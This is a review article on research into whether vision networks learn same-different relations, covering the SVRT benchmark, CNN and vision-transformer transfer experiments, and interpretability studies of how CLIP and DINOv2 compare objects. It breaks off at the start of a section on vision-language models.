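# Same-different relations in vision models: the work of Tartaglini, Lepori, Pavlick, Lake and colleagues

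## What is the same-different problem, and why did neural networks seem unable to solve it?

In the same-different task, a basic test of visual reasoning, the viewer decides whether two objects in an image are the same or different. Tests contain equal numbers of each kind of image, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. Young infants and bees can learn the task. But through the 2010s, neural networks that had overtaken people at classifying photographs failed to learn sameness in any general form, and some researchers came to doubt that ordinary networks ever would.

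Two studies did a lot to change that view. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, tested how well networks trained to tell same from different could do so with unfamiliar kinds of object, and found one pretrained network that did so almost perfectly. Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, then looked inside networks of the same family and found that several work in two stages, first encoding each object and then comparing the encodings.

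The work comes from groups at Brown University and New York University. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist and linguist, leads Brown's Language Understanding and Representation (LUNAR) Lab, whose projects often extend beyond language to reasoning and concepts in general, according to Pavlick's page at Brown, *Ellie Pavlick*. Michael Lepori also worked at Brown. Brenden Lake, Wai Keen Vong and Alexa Tartaglini were at New York University for both the 2023 and 2024 studies. Tartaglini has since moved to Stanford, where her research includes how AI models misread charts. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) is one example. Thomas Serre of Brown joined for the 2024 study, which explained how networks seem to compute sameness. Serre had also co-written the best-known negative result, in 2018, arguing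 that networks could not learn sameness properly.

### Why sameness is abstract

Most image recognition depends on appearance. A network can learn "cup" because cups look alike. *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts*, a review of the field by Stabinger, Peer and colleagues (2020), separates such perceptual concepts from relational ones, which apply only to two or more things at once. Any object can appear in a "same" image or a "different" one, so recognising a particular shape or colour doesn't help a network tell which it is. Matthew Ricci, one of Serre's co-authors in 2018, told Nautilus (*Same or Different?*, 2021) that sameness is about the simplest question one can ask of an image that "has nothing to do with its features".

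Tartaglini and colleagues trained on 1,200 objects at a time, which make 1,200 identical pairs, one for each object, and 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 different pairs. A large enough network could in principle memorize the right answer for every pair, but that would not help it classify pairs of new objects. The training set held 6,400 images, half of them "same", so it could cover less than half a percent of the different pairs. The researchers kept back 300 other objects for choosing training settings and 100 more for the final test, where a network that had only memorized pairs would have to guess.

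New objects that look like the training objects are a fair but fairly easy test. Researchers call a test in-distribution when it uses new objects of the kind used in training, such as fresh squiggles after training on squiggles. An out-of-distribution test uses objects of a visibly different kind, such as photographs after training on squiggles. Only the relation between the objects stays the same, so a trick that happens to work for squiggles will probably fail. Much of the dispute described below is about which of these tests a network must pass to count as having learned "same".

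Animals, including human infants, set the standard for neural networks on this problem. Tartaglini and colleagues cite experiments in which three-month-old infants and honeybees learned to tell displays of two matching objects from displays of two different ones, and infants under a year old needed fewer than ten examples to generalize the relation. Newborn ducklings can imprint on sameness from a single example. Stabinger and colleagues also list pigeons, rats, monkeys and dolphins among the animals that can learn the relation.

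### The networks and how researchers train them

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. During training, a program compares the network's output with the correct answer and adjusts all the weights to reduce the error slightly, repeating this over many examples.

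A convolutional neural network (CNN) applies small filters across the whole image. Early filters respond to local patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger patterns. Because each filter covers a small area, the network can combine information from two distant objects only in its deeper layers. The main example here is ResNet-50, which has 50 layers and about 23 million weights.

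A vision transformer (ViT) first cuts the picture into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches if each is 16 pixels wide. The network turns each patch into a token, a vector (a list of numbers) that represents the patch. Every layer updates the tokens using attention heads, twelve per layer in the models studied. For each token, a head calculates how much weight to give every other token, then mixes in information from them in those proportions. Any two patches can therefore exchange information as early as the first layer, which looks like an advantage for comparing objects on opposite sides of a picture.

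Few researchers now start such networks from random weights ("from scratch") if they can avoid it. They begin with pretraining on a large general collection of images and follow it with fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on the task of interest. The two studies compared several kinds of pretraining:

- ImageNet pretraining teaches a network to assign category labels, such as "barn owl", to between 1.2 and 14 million photographs.
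- CLIP trains on 400 million images with captions, and rewards the network for giving an image and its own caption similar vectors.
- DINO and its successor DINOv2 are self-supervised, meaning that they use no labels. The network learns to produce matching outputs for different views of one picture.
- MAE (masked autoencoding) hides some of the patches and trains the network to fill them in.

### The case against the networks

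The usual test images originated in *Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test* (Fleuret, Li and colleagues, 2011). Its Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT) has 23 problems, each with a hidden rule that divides images into two categories. A program draws irregular closed outlines at random, so neither people nor machines have seen the shapes before. In Problem 1, the basic same-different task, each image contains two outlines, which are identical except for position in one category and different in the other.

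Twenty people tried all 23 problems, with feedback after every answer. They succeeded in 397 of 460 attempts, after an average of about six examples. The researchers also tested boosting, a standard method from before deep learning that combines many weak classifiers. With ten examples of each category, it did no better than guessing, and even with 10,000 it was wrong more than a quarter of the time on six problems. Some of its successes didn't show that it had learned the rule. Problem 8 asks whether a small shape lies inside a large one, but measuring how spread out the black pixels are gets 91% of the answers right. A high score on test images from the same generator can come from a cue unrelated to the rule, and this has been a concern with the task ever since.

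CNNs became the dominant method in computer vision soon afterwards, and Serre's group tried them on the same problems. In *Not-So-CLEVR*, Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) trained nine small CNNs, with two, four or six convolutional layers, on a million images per problem. The networks learned many of the spatial rules ("touching", "left of") well, but did consistently worse on the rules involving sameness. On two of those, the best network did barely better than chance.

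The SVRT problems look different from one another, so the networks' difficulty may have come from the images rather than the same-different rule. To test this, Kim and colleagues used the same images for two questions. Each image contained small square patterns of black and white cells, and a network had to judge either whether the patterns were side by side or one above the other, or whether any two were identical. For each image setting, they trained ten networks from scratch, each on 20 million examples. The networks learned the spatial question immediately in every setting. On the same-different question, more than half of the training runs made no progress once the patterns could appear in an area more than 60 pixels wide.

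Enlarging the patterns from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 cells raises the number of possible patterns from 512 to about 563 trillion, yet the networks performed about equally well. So they cannot have been memorizing the patterns. Kim and colleagues suggested that the networks learn "subtraction templates", which are filters with a positive and a negative region that cancel out when the same pattern lies under both. One such filter works for any pattern, but only for one arrangement of the two objects, and the number of arrangements increases quickly with image size. This was a hypothesis drawn from learning curves, though it fits them well.

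The same researchers then tried two other designs. They trained a relation network, which compares every pair of locations in a CNN's output, on coloured shapes with one combination left out. For example, it might see cyan circles and green squares but never a cyan square. It reached about 90% on its training images but stayed at chance on the missing combination. A "Siamese" network, which received each object as a separate image through its own channel, learned the task easily at every image size. Kim and colleagues concluded that the networks that failed probably lacked a way to pick out individual objects, which brains seem to do through attention, working memory and perceptual grouping, all of which involve feedback. They acknowledged that the Siamese network doesn't solve this problem, because the experimenters had already separated the objects for it.

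### Success on familiar shapes, failure on new ones

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, were not convinced. A network's success with separated objects shows that separation is sufficient, not that it is necessary. It is also unfair to compare a network trained from scratch with people who have a lifetime of visual experience. Funke and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on 28,000 images per problem and got high accuracy on all 23 SVRT problems, including the same-different ones. With only 1,000 images, the same-different problems were again harder than the spatial ones. The high accuracy refutes the claim that feedback is strictly necessary for SVRT. But the test images came from the same generator as the training images, so the result leaves open what the network had learned.

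Puebla and Bowers (2022) addressed that gap in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?* They made nine new sets of images that follow the rule of Problem 1 but use other kinds of object, including regular polygons, filled shapes, coloured outlines, arrows and bent lines. They took pretrained ResNets, trained them on the original squiggles only, and tested them on all ten sets. They measured the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen "same" image a higher "same" score than a randomly chosen "different" image, where 0.5 is guessing. The networks scored above 0.9 on new squiggles and also did well on polygon outlines, which look much like squiggles. On filled shapes, coloured outlines, arrows and bent lines, the best ResNet-50 scored 0.7 or below.

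Training on more varied images helped, but not enough. When Puebla and Bowers trained models on nine sets and tested them on the tenth, every model still did poorly if the tenth was the bent lines. When they trained on all ten and tested on four further sets, the models did poorly on three, one of which was the bent lines with a single horizontal stroke added. A relation network did little better. Siamese versions of ResNet also failed on some new kinds of object, which counts against the idea that separating the objects is all a network needs. Puebla and Bowers concluded that "some sort of symbolic machinery may be necessary" to represent objects apart from the roles they play in a relation, and to bind the two together as needed.

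That seems a bit stronger than the evidence. A "different" pair in the squiggle images is two unrelated shapes, while in the bent lines and the arrows it is the same parts put together another way. The errors on the final four sets were mostly cases of calling different objects the same, which is the mistake a network would make if it had learned "roughly alike". That would not explain why networks trained on squiggles alone had trouble with filled shapes, where the differences are large. Later work also suggests that the training method was part of the problem. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) trained the small CNN designs from 2018 with meta-learning, which searches for starting weights that adapt quickly to each of many related tasks. Their six-layer network reached about 95% or better on every kind of object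 withheld from its training except arrows, bent lines and a set in which the "different" object is a scrambled copy of its partner.

In 2022 none of that was available, and the obvious response was to build the missing machinery into the network. Several groups added modules that sort parts of an image into competing "slots", steer an attention window from object to object, or write objects into an external memory. Puebla and Bowers (2023), in *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory*, compared five of these designs with ResNet-50. They trained ten copies of each on Problem 1 and tested them on 14 sets of images. Three of the five tended to beat ResNet-50 on the sets it found hardest, so the added modules helped somewhat, but no design scored well on all 14 sets. The emergent symbol binding network, designed for abstract rules of this sort, stayed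 at chance even on squiggles. It learned the task only when each object was centred in its own image.

So the special architectures had not settled the question either. None of these experiments had tested an ordinary vision transformer, or pretraining on anything broader than labelled photographs and sketches.

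## Can a pretrained network recognize sameness in objects unlike those it was trained on?

Tartaglini and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, giving each network three starting points: random weights, ImageNet pretraining and CLIP pretraining. A later revision of the 2023 paper added a test on realistic 3D objects and a comparison with networks of other sizes. Lake's publication page, *Brenden M. Lake*, lists the paper as an eight-page article in the 2025 proceedings of the Conference on Cognitive Computational Neuroscience.

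### Four kinds of object

The researchers made four sets of images, each from a different kind of object:

- Squiggles are random closed outlines like those in SVRT, with the lines thickened from one pixel to three so that they stay visible at a small size.
- Alphanumeric objects are handwritten characters from a collection called Omniglot.
- Shapes have colours and textures. Two "different" Shapes differ in outline, colour and texture all at once.
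- Naturalistic objects are photographs of real things on a white background, and look the most like the images used in pretraining.

Each set has 1,600 objects. An image shows two objects, each 64 pixels across, placed at random without overlapping on a white 224-by-224-pixel square. "Same" means identical in every pixel.

For each combination of network, starting point and training set, the researchers searched for the training settings that gave the best accuracy on new objects of the same kind as those in training. They then trained five copies with those settings, tested them on all four sets, and reported the median accuracy. They did not use the unfamiliar kinds of object to choose the settings, so the transfer scores are a fair test.

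Both networks scored about 50% on new squiggles when trained from random weights, even though their error on the training images fell to zero. They had memorized the images, as in earlier work. With ImageNet pretraining, ResNet-50 reached 84.8% and the ViT 95.4%. With CLIP pretraining, they reached 97.7% and 99.6%. Sets with colour were easier, and a ViT trained from random weights on Shapes scored 92.9% on new Shapes.

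### Transfer works mostly in one direction

The table shows the accuracy of the CLIP-pretrained ViT, in percent. Each row gives the results for a network fine-tuned on one set, and the last column is that network's average on the other three.

| Fine-tuned on | Squiggles | Alphanumeric | Shapes | Naturalistic | Average on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 | 97.8 |
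| Alphanumeric | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 | 82.0 |
| Shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 | 68.5 |
| Naturalistic | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 | 72.6 |

Squiggles were the best training set by a wide margin. After fine-tuning on nothing but black outlines, the network judged 96.7% of the photograph images correctly. Fine-tuning on Shapes gave a perfect score on photographs but exactly 50% on squiggles. (A longer table in the paper's appendix has different values for a few cells, such as 99.7% instead of 91.2% for characters to photographs, but the pattern is the same.)

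The likely reason is that a network can compare Shapes or photographs by colour and texture, without learning much about outlines. Squiggles are all black lines on white, so a network that compares colours answers "same" for every pair and is right half the time.

Some of these failures are milder than they look. The network gives each image a score and answers "same" if the score is above a cutoff. Tartaglini and colleagues also reported the ranking measure used by Puebla and Bowers, which doesn't depend on the cutoff. The network fine-tuned on characters got only 55.3% of squiggle images right, yet it scored a "same" image higher than a "different" one 93% of the time. It could tell most of the images apart, but its cutoff was wrong for squiggles. The network fine-tuned on Shapes had a more serious problem, because it scored the "same" squiggle image higher only 62% of the time.

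### What the networks compare

To check the explanation about colour and texture, the researchers made pairs of objects that match in some ways and not in others. After fine-tuning on coloured Shapes, the CLIP ViT classified 88.8% of pairs with the same colour and texture but different outlines as "same". When it was instead fine-tuned on a version of Shapes with every object painted plain grey, so that only the outlines differed, it classified 1.8% of these pairs as "same".

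In the coloured training images, "different" objects always differed in all three ways, so the training didn't indicate the right answer for a pair that matched in two. It would therefore be a little unfair to call the 88.8% an error.

Pretraining also makes a difference. When two objects shared only their colour, a ViT trained from scratch on coloured Shapes classified 85.6% of the pairs as "same", while the CLIP-pretrained ViT did so for 12.3%.

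After fine-tuning on grey Shapes, the ViT classified 4% of pairs as "same" when the two objects had the same outline but different colours and textures, and 47% when only the texture differed. CLIP ResNet-50, after the same fine-tuning, classified about 90% as "same" in both cases. ResNet-50 seems to have learned to match outlines and ignore everything else, while the ViT responds to how alike the objects are overall, including in colours it never saw during fine-tuning.

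Removing colour and texture also helped the ViT transfer. Its accuracy rose from 56.0% to 93.3% on handwritten characters, but only from 50.0% to 55.6% on squiggles. The Shapes set has 16 outlines, so its grey version contains only 16 distinct objects, which probably limited the network's accuracy.

Tartaglini and colleagues report that the CLIP ViT fine-tuned on coloured Shapes is 98.2% accurate on grey ones, which doesn't fit the other results in this part of the paper. Grey objects all have the same colour and texture, and the network calls 88.8% of pairs "same" when they match in colour and texture but differ in shape. It should therefore get only about one in nine of the "different" grey images right, for an overall accuracy of about 56%.

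The appendix table lists 60.6% for this network in the column for grayscale photographs, but the headings for that column and the grey Shapes column are probably swapped. A network fine-tuned on grayscale photographs scores 71.5% in the column labelled grayscale photographs, while one fine-tuned on grey Shapes scores 100% there. If the headings are swapped, CLIP pretraining reduces the reliance on colour and texture by less than the paper says.

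The researchers also suggested that squiggles make such good training material because telling them apart may require a finer comparison. Before fine-tuning, CLIP gives squiggle images very similar vectors. Their average cosine similarity is 0.94, compared with 0.81 for photographs (1 means that two vectors point the same way). Squares of random noise are even more alike, at 0.99, so the researchers tried fine-tuning on those. The CLIP ViT reached 95.3% on new noise and about 97% on Shapes and photographs, but only 65.1% on characters and 50.3% on squiggles. The researchers guess that the model learned to compare a few pixels at matching places in the two squares. That works for textured objects but not for outlines, which are mostly blank space.

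### How much depends on the network

CLIP pretraining contributed more to the transfer from squiggles than the transformer design did. After fine-tuning on squiggles, the CLIP ViT averaged 97.8% on the other sets and the CLIP ResNet-50 averaged 83.9%. With ImageNet pretraining, both designs averaged about 60%.

The ViT is also larger than ResNet-50, with 86 million weights to 23 million. To see whether this mattered, the researchers tested two more networks with ImageNet pretraining: ConvNeXt-B, a CNN with 89 million weights, and DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million. After fine-tuning on Shapes, the small transformer scored 94.5% on photographs and the large CNN 86.9%. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that design matters more than size. That is reasonable for Shapes and photographs, but neither network transferred from squiggles, scoring between 52% and 62% on all the other sets. The study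 has no size comparison for CLIP-pretrained networks, which produced the main result.

In a separate experiment, the ImageNet ViT needed at least 25,600 squiggle training images, four times the usual number, with at least 1,024 different objects, to reach high accuracy out of distribution.

Even the best network wasn't reliable. Four of the five CLIP ViTs fine-tuned on squiggles transferred almost perfectly, but the fifth did much worse on all three unfamiliar sets. CLIP ResNet-50 fine-tuned on characters, the best of the ResNets on the four main sets, had two poor runs out of five. The median doesn't reflect these poor runs. Each network's five runs started from identical pretrained weights and differed only in the order of their training images, so the same training procedure sometimes produces a network that doesn't transfer. Five runs are too few to say how often this happens.

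Near-perfect transfer to other kinds of objects appeared only when fine-tuning changed the whole network. CLIP pretraining alone did not supply a general same-different relation. To test this, the researchers froze the pretrained ViT and trained only a linear classifier, which decides from a weighted sum of the network's outputs. When tested on new images of the kind it was trained on, the classifier scored 81.9% for squiggles and 100% for photographs, so CLIP's outputs already contain some information about sameness. But the classifier trained on squiggles scored only 51% to 56% on the other sets. The one trained on characters scored 50% on squiggles, even though both sets offer only outlines to compare, so it must have been using some other cue. Only the classifier trained on Shapes transferred well to any other set, scoring 90.4% on photographs.

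A ViT could do the task simply by matching image patches one by one. An early experiment with ImageNet-pretrained networks tested whether making this easier would help. In one condition, the researchers lined up photographs of objects with the ViT's patch grid, so that two identical objects produced identical patches. In the other, they placed the objects freely, which gave roughly 100 million possible arrangements. Lining up the patches gave ViT-B/16 no advantage. It scored 100% on new photographs in both conditions, and it transferred slightly better to Shapes after training with free placement (91.0% against 85.6%).

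### Realistic objects seen from different sides

In all four sets, two "same" objects are identical in every pixel, so some form of pixel matching could still explain the results. The 3D test addresses this with 1,024 photorealistic images made from 16 objects, including a rubber duck and a mug. Each object has its own random rotation, so an image of two identical mugs may show the handle of one and the back of the other.

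CLIP ViTs fine-tuned on the flat images reached median scores of 80% to 90% on this test with no further training. Giving both objects the same rotation improved the scores only slightly. None of the ResNets transferred reliably, not even the CLIP-pretrained ones that had done fairly well on flat images. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that ResNets may depend more on pixel-level shortcuts.

Two views of a mug can differ in most of their pixels, so this result is good evidence that the ViTs weren't matching pixels. It is weaker evidence that they had learned an abstract relation, because the ViTs fine-tuned on Shapes also did well, even though they couldn't do the task with squiggles at all. With only 16 objects, comparing overall colour and texture may be enough for many pairs.

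### Objects that are almost the same

Tartaglini and colleagues say their results suggest a "generalizable abstract concept of equality". The image sets of Puebla and Bowers are a harder test of that claim, because some of the objects labeled "different" are very similar. The CLIP ViT fine-tuned on squiggles had perfect or nearly perfect ranking scores on seven of their nine sets of unfamiliar objects. This is impressive because the objects vary in size and the network had trained on a single size. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet did poorly, much as it had for Puebla and Bowers.

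The two exceptions were Lines, the bent lines described earlier, and Arrows. On Lines, the CLIP ViT classified every image as "same". The "different" objects in that set are mirror images of each other. The whole set also consists of one figure, flipped and resized, so a single weakness could lower the score on all of it. The symbols in Arrows sometimes overlap or sit very close together, which may make it hard to separate the two objects. Across all the sets, nearly all the network's mistakes were different objects classified as "same".

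Tartaglini and colleagues explain this with a similarity threshold, above which the network labels two objects "same" even if they aren't identical. This fits several of the results above. CLIP represents squiggles as similar to one another, so fine-tuning on them should produce a stricter threshold than fine-tuning on photographs, and a strict threshold transfers better to easy sets than a loose one does to hard sets. But two random squiggles still differ much more than a polygon and a slightly scrambled copy of it, and the network sometimes labeled such polygon pairs "same". The researchers also mention Jean-Rémy Hochmann's argument that children and animals could pass many same-different tests by recognizing only "same", without a concept of "different".

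Mirror images are the clearest case of this tolerance. When the "different" pairs in the Alphanumeric set are mirror images, the network's accuracy falls from 97.7% to 51.6%, about what it would score if it called almost every mirrored pair "same". Pretraining may be responsible, because many pretraining methods randomly flip pictures left to right to add variety, which teaches a network to treat a picture and its reflection alike.

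A threshold can't fully explain the result on Lines, though. The ranking score on that set was below 0.5, which means mirrored pairs usually got a higher "same" score than identical pairs, and a stricter threshold would not fix that. The network's encoding of the objects must have lost most of the difference between a figure and its reflection before any threshold applied.

A tolerant threshold is in one sense an abstract relation. The answer depends on how two objects compare and very little on what they are, and a threshold learned from black squiggles works for photographs of real things. The tolerance is also useful, because a network that required identical pixels would classify two views of the same mug as different.

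Two objects are either identical or not, however similar they look, as with the letters "b" and "d". The CLIP ViT was fine-tuned to recognize exact identity, but what it learned is closer to judging whether objects are similar enough. That threshold seems to depend on the training pairs and on which differences the network can still detect after pretraining. "Abstract concept of equality" is therefore too strong, at least for this network. It has a general way of judging similarity, which gives nearly perfect answers when different objects are clearly different.

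## How does a vision transformer work out whether two objects are the same?

Two networks with the same accuracy may use quite different procedures, and nobody can check a pretrained network's test images against everything it saw in pretraining. Lepori and colleagues therefore looked for the procedure inside the network, using methods that researchers had mostly developed for language models. They traced where information moves between tokens, then edited the tokens to see whether the answers changed as expected. Most of their results concern DINOv2 and CLIP ViT-B/16, the network that had transferred best in the 2023 study.

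### Two tasks

The images are made from 256 objects, one for each combination of 16 shapes and 16 colours. In the discrimination task, each image shows two objects, and the answer is "same" only if they match in both shape and colour. A "different" pair may differ in only one of these, so the network has to check both. The program that draws the objects adds new random noise to the colours each time, so the network can't simply compare pixels.

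Each object fits inside a block of four patches, so the researchers know which four tokens represent it. Their editing methods depend on this.

Relational match-to-sample (RMTS) is harder than discrimination. An image contains a "display" pair of objects at the top left and a "sample" pair somewhere else, and the network has to decide whether the two pairs show the same relation. For example, if the display pair is two red stars and the sample pair is a blue circle and a green circle, the display pair is "same" and the sample pair is "different", so the correct answer is "different". If a yellow square replaces one of the stars, both pairs are "different" and the correct answer becomes "same". The network therefore has to compare the results of two comparisons. Children under six struggle with this kind of task, as do many animals that can do discrimination. After fine-tuning, CLIP and DINOv2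 scored above 98% on both tasks.

### Where the information goes

Lepori and colleagues first measured, for each attention head, the fraction of attention from an object's tokens that goes to tokens outside that object. They ran the network on 500 "same" and 500 "different" images, took the larger of the two objects' fractions in each image, and averaged these over all the images. A head with a score near 0 combines parts of a single object, while a head with a score near 1 brings in information from outside it.

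CLIP has twelve layers, numbered 0 to 11. In the first six, most heads attend within objects, and from layer 6 on, most do not. Attention within objects peaks at layer 3 on both the discrimination task and RMTS. On the discrimination task, attention between the two objects peaks at layer 6. On RMTS, attention between the members of a pair peaks at layer 5, and attention between the pairs peaks after that. A person might solve the problem in the same order, though the design of a ViT doesn't require it.

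After layer 6, nearly all the attention from object tokens goes to the blank background. The researchers suspect the network uses background tokens to store intermediate results.

Attention patterns show where information could be moving, but not what that information is or whether the network uses it correctly. For example, DINOv2 has a similar two-stage pattern on photorealistic images of 3D objects, but its accuracy on them without further training is 48%, no better than guessing.

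### Swapping one object's colour

The researchers hypothesized that the early layers build a disentangled representation of each object, with colour and shape stored in separate parts. If so, they should be able to change how the network represents an object's colour without affecting how it represents the shape.

One way to test whether a network uses a piece of information is to copy the internal values that may hold it from one run to another. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) give an example in their paper on *pyvene*, the software library used for these experiments. A language model reads "The capital of Spain is", but with some of its internal values copied from a run on "The capital of Italy is". If the answer changes to "Rome", the copied values held information about the country. Swapping values gives better evidence than training a classifier, or "probe", to read the information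 out. In one of their tests, a probe could read the gender of a name from almost every part of a language model, but swapping values changed the model's choice of "he" or "she" in far fewer places.

A token in this ViT is a list of 768 numbers, and colour need not have any of them to itself. Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced by Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, looks for a rotation of the vector that gathers colour into its own coordinates. A colour swap then works like this:

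1. Take a base image with an orange cross and a brown cross. The network answers "different".
2. Take a source image that contains a brown object, and whose own answer is also "different".
3. Run the network on both images up to a chosen layer. Call a token of the orange cross *b* and a token of the brown source object *s*.
4. Rotate both vectors, replace the colour coordinates of *b* with those of *s*, and rotate back.
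5. Continue the base run with the edited tokens. If only the colour has moved, the network now has two brown crosses and should answer "same".

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, give a general formula for step 4. With one source image it is

*b*′ = *R*⁻¹[(1 − *m*) ∘ *Rb* + *m* ∘ *Rs*]

where *R* is the rotation, *m* is a mask with a 1 for each colour coordinate and a 0 for every other, and ∘ means multiplying two lists number by number.

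Suppose a token had only two numbers, with their sum encoding colour and their difference encoding shape. Let *b* be (3, 1) and *s* be (2, 4). Replacing either number in *b* with the corresponding number from *s* would change both properties. But combining the sum from *s*, which is 6, with the difference from *b*, which is 2, gives (4, 2), an object with the colour of *s* and the shape of *b*.

Lepori and colleagues trained a separate rotation *R* and mask *m* for each property at each layer, keeping the network's own weights fixed. Training adjusted *R* and *m* until the edited runs gave the answers that the hypothesis predicts. The researchers then tested the trained rotations and masks on new pairs of images.

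They also guarded against the method succeeding for the wrong reason. The source image's answer is "different", so copying that answer could not produce "same". During training they shuffled the source object's four patches, so that colour from the bottom left of one object might go into the top right of the other. The method can only work with shuffled patches if every patch carries a code for the whole object.

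On both tasks, the swaps succeeded for colour and shape in CLIP's early layers, and DINOv2 gave similar results. From layer 5 onwards, the success rate fell to chance or below. By that point the network has probably compared the objects and no longer needs the original codes.

As a control, the researchers took the colour or shape from the wrong object in the source image. This did no better than chance, although it should have worked if any disturbance could flip the answer or if every token held information about both objects.

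### Could the method find structure that isn't there?

A rotation of 768 numbers can be adjusted in many ways, so the search might succeed by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed how this can happen in a network small enough to work out by hand. The network turns an input *x* into three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), then outputs zero times the first plus twice the second plus the third. The output is always *x*, and it comes entirely from the third value.

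If we run the network with *x* = 1 and copy in information from a run with *x* = 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two values equally, the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output matches the *x* = 5 run because the swap uses variation in the first value, which the output ignores, to make the second value nonzero when it is normally zero. The result looks as if that direction stored the input.

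Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small, a language model, on a task where it chooses between two names. They looked at an MLP layer, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. Swapping the layer's activation along one direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47% on average. When they removed the part of that direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Swapping the whole activation slightly increased the preference.

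A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. The residual stream is the running total of every layer's output. Later layers get everything at that token through it, so a swap there is less likely to take effect through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to the word "illusion". They showed that even the third value in the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the input, fails the proposed test. Without the part that cannot affect the output, the swap from 5 into 1 gives 1.8. They also criticised an experiment on factual recall that trained a direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. This criticism is fair but doesn't apply to the GPT-2 Small experiment, which used new names and sentences for testing.

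The colour and shape results avoid the practices that each side criticised, because Lepori and colleagues edited the residual stream and tested on new images. They also allowed only rotations, which are linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that sufficiently flexible non-linear maps can find near-perfect matches even in networks that cannot do the task, while linear maps come close only in a fully trained network. The method's failure from layer 5 onwards is also reassuring, because a method that could create its own route at any layer should have worked there too.

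### Which patches belong together?

Unlike with the neat four-patch objects, in a photograph the network would first have to work out which patches belong to which object. Li, Salehi and colleagues, in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025), tested whether pretrained ViTs represent this. They trained a probe to decide whether two patches of a photograph show the same object. The probe multiplies features of one patch's token by features of the other's, much as attention does.

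Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always answering "different" is 72.6% accurate. The probe reached 90.2% accuracy on a large DINOv2 model and 82.9% on a large CLIP model. In a test image with three red cars, two of them identical, DINOv2's middle layers separated the individual cars, while its later layers increasingly grouped all the red cars together.

This fits the idea that networks build object codes first and need them less later. The layers don't match exactly, since the probe did best about two thirds of the way through CLIP, well after colour swaps stop working in the 2024 study. But Li's networks are larger, were not fine-tuned on same-different tasks, and were processing real scenes, where finding the objects is much harder.

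Some evidence suggests that the networks use this information. DINOv2's score for dividing images into labelled regions fell from 44.1 to 39.2 when Li and colleagues shuffled the part of its tokens that the probe relies on. They did not test any task that involves comparing objects.

### Does the comparison work for colours that don't exist?

A network with a fully abstract same-different relation would classify two identical colour codes as "same" even if they didn't correspond to a real colour. Lepori and colleagues tested this with the colour and shape coordinates they had found. In images whose objects differed only in colour, for example, they put the same invented vector into the colour coordinates of both objects, which should change the answer to "same". They also put two different invented vectors into "same" images, which should change the answer to "different".

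They made the vectors in four ways:

- Sums of the codes of two real objects worked well.
- Averages of two real codes worked less well.
- Vectors with each number drawn separately from the range found in real codes had limited success.
- Random vectors, unrelated to real codes, did not work at all.

All of the edits worked best at layers 2 and 3.

Averages and sums gave different results, which is a little surprising because each average is half of the corresponding sum. One possible reason is that two averages are only half as far apart as their sums. If the network judges whether codes are similar enough to count as the same, as the transfer results suggested, it could mistake two different averages for the same colour. The study doesn't report enough detail to check this.

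In the third test, drawing each number separately destroys any relationships between the numbers. The researchers also put the same vector into all four patches of an object, whereas the sums and averages could vary from patch to patch. These changes may partly explain the poor result.

### A direction for "same"

The relational match-to-sample (RMTS) task allows another test, because the network has to represent each pair as "same" or "different" before it can answer. Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to read this judgment from a pair's tokens. They then took two directions from the probe's weights, one for "same" and one for "different", and added one of them to the tokens.

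In the example with two red stars and two circles of different colours, the right answer is "different" because only the stars match. Adding the "different" direction to the stars should make the network treat both pairs as "different" and answer "same". This worked reliably in CLIP at layer 5, where attention within pairs also peaks, and it worked extremely well in DINOv2. Adding the "same" direction to a pair that was already "same" had little effect, so the edit wasn't just disrupting the network.

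In CLIP's deeper layers, the edit stopped working, even though the probe could still read the judgment almost perfectly. The information is still in those tokens, but the network has presumably used it already. The probe's high accuracy alone would have suggested that the judgment in those layers still affected the model's output.

Lepori and colleagues call the relation "somewhat abstract", and their experiments show fairly precisely what that means. The comparison works on some colours and shapes that are new to the network, as long as their codes are built from the codes of real colours and shapes. Its result has the same form for any of the 256 objects. This rules out a memorized list of matching pairs, but the comparison is not a general rule that would work for any two codes. The editing experiments used only these simple shapes, so they don't show that the same directions would work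 for squiggles or photographs.

### Relations in vision-language models

Vision-language models take in pictures and text and answer in words. In October 2026, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues gave these models a different kind of RMTS task, without fine-tuning, in *Matching Object or Relation?*

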